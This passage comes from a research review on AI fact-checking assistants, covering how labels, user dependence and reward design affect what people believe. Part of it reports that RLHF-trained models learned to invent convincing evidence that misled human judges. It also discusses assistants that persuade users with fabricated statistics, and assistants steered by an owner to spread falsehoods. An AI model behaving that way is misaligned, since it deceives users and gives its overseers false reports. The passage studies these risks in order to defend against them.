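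The main practical obstacle is that the procedure called for a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A newsroom could provide one, but someone using a chatbot alone could not. An assistant could still ask for the user's guess first and, if its own answer differs, show the evidence that would settle the question. The reanalysis did not test this version.

Asking first could also make people cling to a wrong guess. Participants in He and colleagues' experiments changed their ratings considerably after seeing the chatbot's verdict, though, so this is not inevitable. (Withholding the verdict for a while may also help people learn, as the next section discusses.)

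### Why "AI-generated" is not a verdict

People may also ask an assistant whether a text or picture is AI-generated. The answer doesn't settle whether the text is accurate or the picture is correctly described. A journalist can use AI to summarize an accurate article, and a genuine photograph can have a false caption.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling headlines "AI-generated" made people doubt them whether they were true or false. In the first experiment, the label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label. It also lowered ratings of headlines that humans had written. Without labels, participants rated the AI-written versions slightly more accurate than the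 originals. The labels did not reduce trust in the news as a whole.

The second experiment suggests that people doubted the labeled headlines because they assumed AI had written the whole article. The label had no significant effect when participants learned AI had only improved the style or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they learned AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the effect was about the same as with no explanation.

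*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) replicated the main result with 3,861 British adults from a random probability sample. Participants read a mock BBC article about universal basic income. Labeling the article as written by ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but did not make people more worried about misinformation in general. The effect was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

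Labeling images as AI-generated can reduce discernment. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States true and false claims with either AI-generated or human-made images. The labels helped people reject false claims with AI-generated images, but also made them doubt true claims with AI-generated images and believe more false claims with human-made images. Overall, d′ fell slightly, from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them, while the threshold did not change significantly. People seem to have used the label as a clue to whether the claim was true.

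An assistant should therefore say separately whether AI generated the picture and whether the claim it illustrates is true. It could say, "AI generated this picture, but the flood it illustrates did happen." If the claim is false, the assistant should say so, since calling the picture AI-generated does not tell the user whether the claim is true.

### One claim, answered twice

The following example is an illustration, and all its details are invented. A user asks whether it is true that the council has closed the Mill Street bridge because it is about to collapse, and that it will stay shut for two years. One assistant replies:

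> I would be careful with posts like this. Alarming claims about unsafe infrastructure often spread online without evidence, and local pages and social media are often unreliable. I couldn't find any major news outlet confirming this claim, so I would be skeptical of it until there is official confirmation.

Almost every sentence in this answer would fit thousands of other claims, true or false. National news outlets rarely cover the closure of a small bridge, so their silence means little. The user may conclude that the bridge is open and that the local newspaper made the story up. Another assistant checks each part of the claim:

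> The bridge is closed, but it is not about to collapse. The council's notice from Tuesday says it has closed the bridge to all traffic as a precaution. The inspection report says that two supports have rusted and need replacing, and that there is "no immediate risk of collapse". I'm very confident about the closure and what the inspectors found, because I read both documents. I can't tell yet whether the bridge will stay shut for two years. The council says it will publish a repair schedule next month, so the lack of one now is no reason to think the two-year figure is wrong.

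## Do people learn to judge for themselves or come to depend on the assistant?

People seem to learn little about judging new claims from using a fact-checking assistant. In the best controlled experiment so far, people who had used an AI fact-checker were no better at judging new claims ten days later than people who had read unrelated news. It is less clear whether an assistant makes people worse. In a month-long study, users became much worse at judging new claims without the assistant, but the study had no comparison group.

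### A month with a persuasive chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain through three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. Two were real and two AI-generated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

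The chatbot used GPT-4o with web search and instructions adapted from the experiments on conspiracy beliefs. It argued with participants who were wrong and backed up those who were right. The researchers had removed the items it misjudged in testing, so participants could safely follow its advice.

With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But when participants judged new items alone immediately afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this fall was on fake items, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks.

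This is lost vigilance, the opposite of generalized distrust. Suppose the unaided user from the earlier example still accepts 70 of 100 true claims but now accepts 56 of 100 false ones, up from 30. The threshold (c) falls from 0 to −0.34, and discernment (d′) falls from 1.05 to 0.37. If only the threshold had fallen, a user who accepted 56 false claims would have accepted about 88 true ones. A test that counted only wrongly rejected true claims would miss the problem, because that count stays at 30.

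#### What the fall does and doesn't show

Participants' accuracy before they used the chatbot was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the change was not significant (95% interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise). Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall in accuracy after using the chatbot came partly from short-term dependency or tiredness, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

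However, the two falls may not really differ. The gap between them is 8.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 21 points, calculated from the published figures and assuming that the errors in the two estimates are independent. The results may reflect a temporary lapse after each use, a gradual decline, or some of both.

The study had no comparison group that did the same tasks and never used a chatbot, so it is also unclear whether the chatbot caused either fall. Participants may have been bored by the third 40-minute session, or the later fakes may have been harder to spot. Each person judged only two new fakes per session. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, likewise cautions against reading the decline as an effect of AI use. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, so the results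 describe the more persistent participants.

Participants' impressions are a poor guide to what they learned. The researchers classed 27% as initially sceptical but later feeling that the AI was teaching them, although average accuracy was falling. Another participant said of the chatbot's source checking, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process."

### Guided evidence, a verdict or a search

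In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checking assistant of the same name and tested it in an experiment with 961 Americans. Unlike the month-long study, their experiment included a comparison group.

One group used a guided version of Althea, in which participants chose what to look at (the claim's source, existing fact-checks, other evidence or opposing arguments) and gave their own view as they went. A second group got a summary that opened with a verdict. A third searched for themselves, using their usual websites and tools, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, participants judged claims without Althea.

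| Group | Accuracy in the first session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided evidence | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Summary with a verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Searching alone | 73.2% | – | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Both AI groups did best at first, but on new claims they did no better than the group that had read unrelated news. This is the experiment's most reliable result because the researchers assigned people to these three groups at random. It suggests that using the AI didn't teach people much or cause a very large loss of skill. The published figures imply that the summary changed later unaided accuracy by between −8 and +7 points, and the guided version by between −10 and +5. The experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show the effects of months of use.

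Even the corrections of particular claims largely faded, unlike the effect of the conspiracy dialogues, which lasted two months. After ten days, the AI groups were only about 8 or 9 points more accurate than the news group on claims they had already checked.

The guided version was an imperfect test of withholding the verdict, because in a sample conversation it displayed its own interim decision, "Not Enough Evidence", and then a professional fact-checker's rating, "True". Participants could wait for these instead of weighing the evidence. They still used more kinds of checking than the summary group, an average of 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.1, but people who used more kinds were no more accurate ten days later.

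#### Was searching alone really better?

The search group's lead of 16 to 18 points on new claims is weaker evidence that practice helps than its size suggests, because Churina and colleagues added this group in a second phase, after randomly assigning participants to the other three. Its members resembled the other participants in age, gender, education and politics, but they may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

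Only 45.8% of them completed the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. If the less able searchers dropped out, the group's follow-up average would be too high. Those who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session, compared with 71.0% for those who did not, but this difference could be due to chance.

As a harsher test, the researchers removed the search group's best scorers until its return rate effectively matched each of the other groups'. Its average fell from 77.1% to between 63.0% and 66.7%, which was still above the other groups' averages, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. For the lead to disappear, the people who did not return would have had to average between 43% and 48% on the new claims. That seems low for people who had scored 71% with a search, but it is possible without one, since guessing among the three possible answers would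 give 33%.

Dropout is not the only difficulty:

- The search group worked without Althea both times, whereas the AI groups lost a tool they had practised with.
- At the follow-up, the search group judged five claims and the others judged ten.
- People who had searched the first time may have searched again, even though the follow-up was meant to be without tools. Their nearly unchanged accuracy would fit this explanation.

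The higher score may not mean better discernment. Of the ten claims listed for the first session, six were false, two were mixed and two were true. The results for new claims combine true and false ones. If the new claims were also mostly false, people could have scored higher just by becoming more suspicious.

Practice could still be worthwhile, since research on learning has often found that people remember more when they have to work out an answer themselves. But participants rated the search group's follow-up session 3.5 out of 5, while every other batch of sessions averaged at least 4.4. Churina and colleagues also cite research in which searching online made people more likely to believe false claims.

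### Do other skills fade?

Research on other tasks shows that people who use AI can lose skill. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite an experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better than other students during practice but worse in the exam. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who lost an AI's help with fraction problems solved fewer and skipped more than people who had never had it. Those who had never had the help seem to have dropped out at a higher rate, which may have exaggerated the difference.

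The best-known example of people losing skill after using AI at work is disputed. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Trattner also describes a decision-making experiment in which AI help neither damaged people's skill nor taught them anything.

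High scores with an assistant don't always mean that someone has learned to do the task alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused the gap. But the people who asked did worse alone than their performance with the AI had suggested.

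### Would people notice if an assistant was always wrong?

Losing skill matters more if users also cannot tell when the assistant is failing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on overreliance, which means following an assistant even when it is wrong.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants got feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

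| Experiment | Participant's confidence beforehand | Feedback | Advisor always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | High | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | High | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | High | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

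Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. The third experiment is the strongest evidence that feedback matters, because the researchers assigned feedback at random. Its fifth question was one that participants had answered correctly and confidently, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

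People resisted some of the false answers. In the third experiment, when participants who talked with the AI without feedback initially disagreed with it in the first four conversations, they adopted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet those who had talked with the always-wrong assistant trusted it no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In the second experiment, participants estimated that the always-right assistant made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, but they didn't follow it any more often.

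Trust also started high. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. This left little room for a good record to raise trust, so feedback mainly lowered trust in assistants that made mistakes.

The AI was barely more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood when people were unsure, which is when they are most likely to ask an assistant. Across the experiments, the truth had an advantage of about 17 points among participants who were 90% confident beforehand, but only about 1 point among those who were 50% confident. Participants who rated their expertise in a subject more highly were no harder to persuade, although those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

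These experiments suggest that people are poor at detecting errors, but they can't be used to estimate how often assistants mislead people. The questions were reasoning puzzles instead of news. Participants were mostly students, could not look anything up, and took part in a single session with no reward for accuracy. The AI was instructed to argue for its assigned answer, whether right or wrong.

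### When does dependence matter?

A person who judges 90% of claims correctly with an assistant and 70% without it may have judged 70% correctly before ever using it, and so may not have lost any ability. Trattner uses the term "verification on loan" for cases where the tool helps people while they have it and they later do as well without it as a comparison group of similar people who had not used it. People would have lost ability if they later did worse than that group.

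Relying on a more accurate source is often reasonable. Few people can work out whether two medicines interact, and for most people, learning how wouldn't be worth the time. Maier and colleagues note that handing a task to a tool does harm mainly when the person needs the practice. By the calculation in the previous section, someone who is right 70% of the time should generally follow an assistant that is right more than about 84% of the time.

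People read most claims without the assistant, so a small loss of unaided judgement could outweigh a large gain on the claims they check. Suppose someone checks one claim in five and gains 21 points of accuracy on those, as in the month-long study. That adds 4.2 points to their overall accuracy. A fall of just 5.25 points on the other four fifths would cancel the gain. With a fall of 15.3 points, they would have to check about 42% of all claims to break even. This calculation weights every claim equally and assumes that the fall lasts, which the study did not establish.

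Dependence is also dangerous when the assistant is wrong about something important, because a user who can no longer recognize a weak argument is unlikely to catch the mistake. The risk depends on the subject, since an assistant that is reliable on vaccine safety may not be reliable on an event from an hour ago.

In the worst case, an owner, government or hacker steers the assistant's answers. Millions of users could then receive the same falsehood, and few might recognize it as deliberate. Participants in a study by Jones and colleagues rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely as explanations for the always-wrong assistant's false statements (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Independent fact-checkers and news organizations therefore remain useful for checking an assistant, even one that is usually more accurate than they are.

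### Which designs might teach?

The best-supported way to reduce dependence is to show people how much help they have been requesting and what this means for their skills, although the evidence comes from fraction problems rather than fact-checking. In a preregistered experiment by Maier and colleagues, most of the 704 participants practised with an AI that offered guidance and gave full answers only on request. Some participants saw this feedback between problems. Their odds of requesting a full answer fell by about half, and their odds of success in a later test without AI rose by about half. Offering more points for using less help had no detectable effect.

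A fact-checking assistant could do something similar by occasionally saying to a user, "You have asked me for a verdict on the last ten claims. Would you like to judge the next one before I do?" No one has tested whether this would improve people's judgement of news.

There is weaker evidence that guiding questions help people learn to judge for themselves. In the month-long study, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though slightly worse while the chatbot was helping. The researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and this result was barely significant, so it could easily be due to chance. Trattner proposes a direct test, in which one group judges the evidence before seeing the verdict and another sees the verdict first. Althea's guided version is the closest existing test, and it produced no lasting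 gain.

Refusing to give answers is riskier. In the mathematics experiment, a version of the AI that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of the harm. But Maier and colleagues cite other research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners, and users can switch to a less restrictive chatbot. Some questions are also urgent, such as whether a baby food is unsafe, and people should not have to complete a lesson before getting an answer.

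Users may also learn more by explaining their thinking. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help with a game generally gave players no reliable advantage after it ended. But players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their turns later did better than people who had never had the AI's help. They chose to think aloud, so they may have been more engaged to begin with.

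Short lessons with a few practice items have mostly had disappointing results. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that teaching people how AI generates images did not help them spot fakes, and suggests that ten practice trials with feedback may be too few. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people read about 13 groups of misinformation strategies and practised on three claims with feedback. Their discernment, measured by the rating gap, did not improve significantly on average, but the effect depended on how familiar the claims were.

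Enjoyment is not a reliable sign of learning either. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (2026) lists a study of 71 adults in which players of *Bad News* felt they had learned more than people who read an informational text, but did not gain significantly more knowledge.

An assistant could instead spread practice over weeks by occasionally asking the user to judge a claim with a well-established answer, then explaining the evidence. At least half of these claims should be true, so that the practice does not reward doubting everything. The assistant could also tell users when one of its earlier verdicts was wrong, since Jones and colleagues found that people adjust their trust when they learn of errors. A captured assistant would not admit its errors, so users would also need to hear about them from someone else.

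## How should the model be trained and instructed?

Developers should reward a fact-checking assistant for leaving its users with accurate beliefs about both true and false claims, and penalize it for using invented or misleading evidence to do so. Rewarding only correct verdicts or user approval leaves out part of this goal. In the closest experiment so far, researchers trained a model on how its explanations changed real people's decisions. The model made people clearly more accurate, but the main task was spotting AI-written text, not checking facts.

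### Rewarding correct verdicts

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of documents. Post-training then shapes how it answers. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it generates answers and becomes more likely to give the kind that receive high rewards.

The simplest reward for a fact-checker is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model's evidence gives a claim a 55% chance of being true. Answering "true" earns 0.55 on average, while "unsure" earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this as a key limitation of such rewards.

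*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses it by having the model state its confidence in its answer and scoring the confidence too. With squared error as the score, the reward is

R = k − (q − k)²

where k is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a 60% chance of being correct, claiming 100% confidence earns 0.20 on average, while claiming 60% earns 0.36. The model does best by choosing the likelier answer and stating its confidence honestly.

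Training a model to state its confidence can work well. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, on factual questions. Asking a model to evaluate its own answers reduced the error only from 0.357 to 0.340, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning to state its confidence had an error of 0.036. That model answered only 27.4% of the questions correctly, so a model can be well calibrated without knowing much.

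Even when a model is well calibrated, its users can misjudge how likely its answers are to be right. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research that found a persistent gap between a model's internal probabilities and the confidence people took from its explanations.

### Rewarding approval

Developers can also ask people which answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is useful where no answer key exists, but people may prefer an answer because it is convincing.

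*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. The table shows how their judgements changed after the models were trained.

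| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward based on two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

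The models became barely more correct, although people approved of their work more often. The question-answering model had learned to invent more believable evidence, pick out helpful passages and stop contradicting itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

These models are old and were tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants. But the incentive remains. A user who believes a false rumor may give a thumbs down to an accurate correction, and an assistant trained on such ratings would learn to agree with its users.

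### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A third target is what the user believes after reading the answer. Let b be the probability that the user then gives to the claim, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier loss is

L = (b − y)²

The loss is 0 for a user who is certain and right, 1 for one who is certain and wrong, and 0.25 for one who thinks the chances are even. The assistant's reward is the negative of the loss, so a smaller loss means a higher reward.

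The loss does not push users towards certainty when the evidence is weak. If a share p of claims with similar evidence is true, the average loss is

p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b² = (b − p)² + p(1 − p)

The assistant can only affect the first term on the right, which is smallest when b equals p. When the evidence is right 80% of the time, convincing users completely gives an average loss of 0.20, while leaving them 80% sure gives 0.16.

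The claims used in training must include true ones. Otherwise, training could reward an assistant that answers every question with a vague warning and so lowers every user's belief in a claim from, say, 0.6 to 0.3, whether or not the claim is true.

| Claims | Loss at a belief of 0.6 | Loss at a belief of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All false | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| All true | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Half true, half false | 0.26 | 0.29 |

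If all the claims are false, the warning appears very successful, and training would reinforce it. When half are true, the warning does slight harm. It reduces the average loss whenever more than 55% of the claims are false, so adding only a few true claims would not stop training from reinforcing it.

This matters because developers are likely to train models on fact-checkers' archives. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* analyzed a database of 214,646 claims, of which fact-checkers had rated 76.3% false, 4.3% true and the rest somewhere in between. If a developer kept only the claims rated true or false, about 95% would be false, and the same useless warning would cut the average loss from 0.35 to 0.11. The model would learn to leave users about 5% sure of any claim it had no evidence about. Yet Wack and Warren estimate that about half the posts people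 asked Grok to check in early 2026 were accurate.

#### Finding true claims to train on

The obvious way to balance true and false claims in a dataset is to discard false ones until the numbers are equal. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) did this with a database in which 90% of claims were false. That left a much smaller dataset, with only 30 true claims from 2024.

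Even fewer true claims are available in other languages. In *M4FC* (2025), a collection of fact-checked images and claims in ten languages, nearly all the true claims are in English or Portuguese, because many fact-checkers in other languages never write about true claims. All the Arabic claims are false, so a model trained on the collection could learn to reject any claim in Arabic.

Developers can generate true claims automatically, but these may be too easy to recognize. The generated claims in *M4FC* averaged 109 characters, compared with 77 for the real ones, and contained more names. A model could score well by accepting long claims as true, and *M4FC* advises against training on the version with generated claims.

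It would be safer to collect true claims from the same places as false ones, for example by including posts that users doubted but that turned out to be accurate. The true claims should include surprising and emotional ones, because if every startling claim in the training data is false, the model will learn to treat startling news as false, even an accurate report that a president has been captured.

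### From calibrated wording to better decisions

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, made an early attempt to reward a model for what its readers believe. They defined a model as well calibrated if its readers could make well-calibrated forecasts after reading its text. The training had two stages:

1. The researchers had a small model, Llama 2 7B, write many paragraphs on the same subject. A second model summarized them and added a level of confidence to each statement, based on how many of the paragraphs agreed. The first model then learned to write like the summaries.
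2. The model wrote a new paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer a related question, giving a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the correct answer.

Like the Brier loss, the logarithmic loss is lowest on average when a reader reports honest probabilities. It penalizes false certainty much more, since the loss is infinite if the reader gives the right answer zero probability.

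Both human and simulated readers of the trained model's output were considerably better calibrated than readers of output from a version trained only to be factual, and at least as accurate. Calibration also improved on science questions and biographies, which were not part of the training.

Band and colleagues told readers to ignore anything they already knew, which a fact-checking assistant cannot ask of its users. Suppose a user thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true and moves only halfway toward the confidence the assistant states. If the evidence supports 80%, the assistant must claim to be 100% sure to bring the user to 80%. A reward based only on the user's final belief would therefore teach the assistant to exaggerate to stubborn users.

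Later work trains models to express uncertainty by several other methods, including having them imitate a larger, better-calibrated model. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) surveys these methods and notes that models still often express too little uncertainty.

#### Training on real decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) based the reward on real people's choices. The task was to judge whether a short Reddit-style post was written by a person or by AI. The model offered hints, each beginning "Look for", instead of a verdict.

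The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had seen hints from existing models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a simulator to predict how people would decide after reading a given post and its hints. They rewarded a Qwen model when the simulator predicted a correct decision. Finally, they randomly assigned 1,277 new people to one of seven conditions.

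| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on human-written posts | Accuracy on AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Hints from five other methods | 51.2–55.2% | 59.9–63.3% | Below 50% |
| Hints trained on people's decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The five other methods included rewarding the model for its own correct verdicts and for hints that people preferred. These hints mostly made people more inclined to say that a person had written the post, whether or not that was true. One reason is that fewer than 40% of the hints for AI-written posts pointed to signs of AI, compared with 81.4% when the model was trained on people's decisions.

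People who saw only the post were about as good as chance at recognizing human-written posts, with a d′ (a measure of discernment) of about 0.01. For people with the trained hints, d′ was 0.71. The threshold for calling a post human-written hardly changed, so the gain was in discernment. With the same method, accuracy at guessing a politician's party from a speech also rose from about 51% to 61.7%.

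Someone judging a Reddit post has only the text to go on, but a fact-checking assistant can find a court record or a video instead of relying on style.

### How the belief reward can go wrong

#### Wrong labels

Training can only be as accurate as its labels. If a fifth of the true claims of some kind are labeled "false", the reward is highest when users are 80% sure of such claims, even if the evidence for them is conclusive.

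Automatic labelling may skew such errors towards "false". *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) had two language models check claims that another model had generated from tables of statistics. One often labelled a claim false because a number was rounded, and the researchers had to tell it to allow for rounding. Most of the other's "false" labels were still due to small rounding differences. An assistant trained on these labels might tell people that a report of "about 2 million" is false because the true figure is 1.98 million.

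Developers can reduce the problem by collecting several independent labels for each claim and leaving out or down-weighting claims on which competent fact-checkers disagree. But discarding all disputed claims would remove the model's practice in saying "unsure", so some should stay in, with a label y between 0 and 1.

#### Simulated users

Asking people what they believe after every practice answer would be slow and expensive, so training relies on simulated users. *Ask or Answer* (2026), for example, trains an assistant to decide whether to ask a question or answer when talking with someone who believes health misinformation. Its simulated users have nine profiles that combine different levels of health literacy and attachment to the belief. Human raters gave them 3.87 out of 5 for matching their profiles. This tests whether the simulated users stay in character, which is easier than changing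 their minds for the same reasons real people do.

Shu and colleagues asked a language model to act as a participant. It was right 76.4% of the time with the original hints, compared with 51.3% for people. When they trained the hints on the model's decisions instead of people's, real people were right only 55.2% of the time. The model could probably already recognize AI-written text, so it did not need the help people needed.

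Simulated readers may also interpret words differently than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to expressions of uncertainty, both positive and negative. An assistant trained on such a reader would choose weaker words than it should. A phrase that makes the simulated reader 70% sure might leave a person only 60% sure, so users would doubt true claims too much. Stating probabilities as numbers avoids this distortion, although people also disagree about what the numbers mean.

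#### Persuasion by any means

The Brier loss depends on the user's final belief, not on how they reached it. A model that convinces someone of a true claim with an invented statistic therefore gets the same reward as if the statistic were real. The user now also believes the false statistic, but that doesn't affect the reward.

In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims hardly weakened its debunking, so honesty may cost little. A developer could build it into the reward:

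R = −(b − y)² − (q − y)² − λm

Here q is the probability the assistant states, m is the number of statements its sources do not support, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The middle term discourages exaggeration. With the stubborn user above, the assistant would do best by claiming 84% instead of 100%, and a heavier weight on the middle term would bring the figure closer to the honest 80%.

This formula is an untested suggestion, and it would not catch an assistant that selects only the true facts that support its verdict. Having the simulated user read the best opposing evidence before reporting a belief could help, because an answer that left out something important would then lose much of its effect.

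### Teaching a model the tricks of misinformation

Instead of changing the reward, a developer can write instructions, for example a list of manipulation techniques to watch for. Guo, Ye and colleagues tested such a list on models and people in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*.

The list of persuasive strategies comes from claims that 236 organizations fact-checked in 51 languages between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o identified the persuasive tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted these into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. Conspiracy theories often appeared with fabricated information and appeals to fear.

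These figures don't show how useful the strategies are for spotting falsehoods, because so few of the claims were true. The list might make readers suspicious of rhetoric, so the researchers also wrote a reminder that persuasive technique describes how someone communicates a claim, not whether it is true. The model's version added an instruction to judge plausibility separately from style.

#### What happened to the models

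The models played 50 simulated Americans and rated how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the researchers took the 40 true ones from news and official sources. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on the true claims and the 105 false ones for which it reported having no factual basis.

| Instructions | True claims | False claims | AUC |
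|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.680 |
| Consider whether the claim is accurate | 5.11 | 3.95 | 0.701 |
| List of strategies | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.602 |
| Reminder only | 5.45 | 4.17 | 0.742 |
| List and reminder | 5.40 | 3.44 | 0.812 |

The list alone made Gemini less likely to accept true claims and did not improve its judgment of false ones. The reminder reversed this harm, and the list and reminder worked best together. Gemini's training data extended beyond the events in question, so it may have covered some of the true claims Gemini became less likely to accept.

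For GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, the list alone raised AUC from 0.682 to 0.818 on the full set of claims, and adding the reminder barely changed it (0.812). Instructions that are harmless in one model can therefore worsen another's performance, so a developer who changes models needs to retest the instructions.

The improvements probably overstate how much the list would help with everyday claims. GPT-4o generated four fifths of the false claims from prompts containing the same kinds of strategies as the list, while the true claims were plain statements, such as one about the length of the Olympic opening parade. The dispute over inoculation involves the same problem with test items. True claims written in an alarming style would be a harder and fairer test.

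#### What happened to people

In July 2026, 749 Americans each received one of the same five briefings and rated 20 claims, 7 true and 13 false. Belief in true claims averaged 5.08 or 5.09 in every group, including the one that saw the list without the reminder. Unlike Gemini, the participants did not lose belief in true claims.

The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). It had widened the gap by 1.29 points among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, so a developer who had tested only with them would have expected a large benefit.

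The result looks slightly better when measured by AUC, which rose from 0.76 to 0.80, a change that was just significant without correction for multiple tests. The briefing helped more with unfamiliar claims, widening the gap by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, but participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers. Dropout was also higher in the groups that studied the list, at 15% compared with 8% in the others.

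Guo and colleagues also found that the same list helped GPT-4o write false claims that were more believable to simulated readers. The full briefing more than offset this advantage, but that test contained no true claims, so it could not measure discernment.

### Does post-training make models doubt the wrong people?

An assistant on a social network may see who posted a claim. A history of false posts is relevant, but the person's job usually is not. AlDahoul and Zaki (*From Leniency to Suspicion*, 2026) tested whether post-training changes how much a model relies on information about the poster. They gave six families of models fact-checked political claims with invented profiles of the posters, and compared the models before and after post-training.

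Post-training raised discernment in all six models. Discernment was measured as how much more strongly a model leaned towards "false" on false claims than on true ones, on the same bell-curve scale as z. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.85 before post-training and from 1.11 to 2.34 after. This is encouraging, but some of the rise could come from models giving more extreme probabilities, just as people who use the ends of a rating scale show a wider gap without judging better.

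The open recipe Tülu-3 also introduced a slight bias. In the two models trained with it or a close variant, claims from service and manual workers became more suspect relative to the same claims from accountants, executives and doctors. The change was 0.021 in one model and 0.023 in the other on the same scale, or a little under one percentage point for a claim the model rates as equally likely to be true or false. Meta's own post-training, applied to the same original model as one of these two, did not produce this bias.

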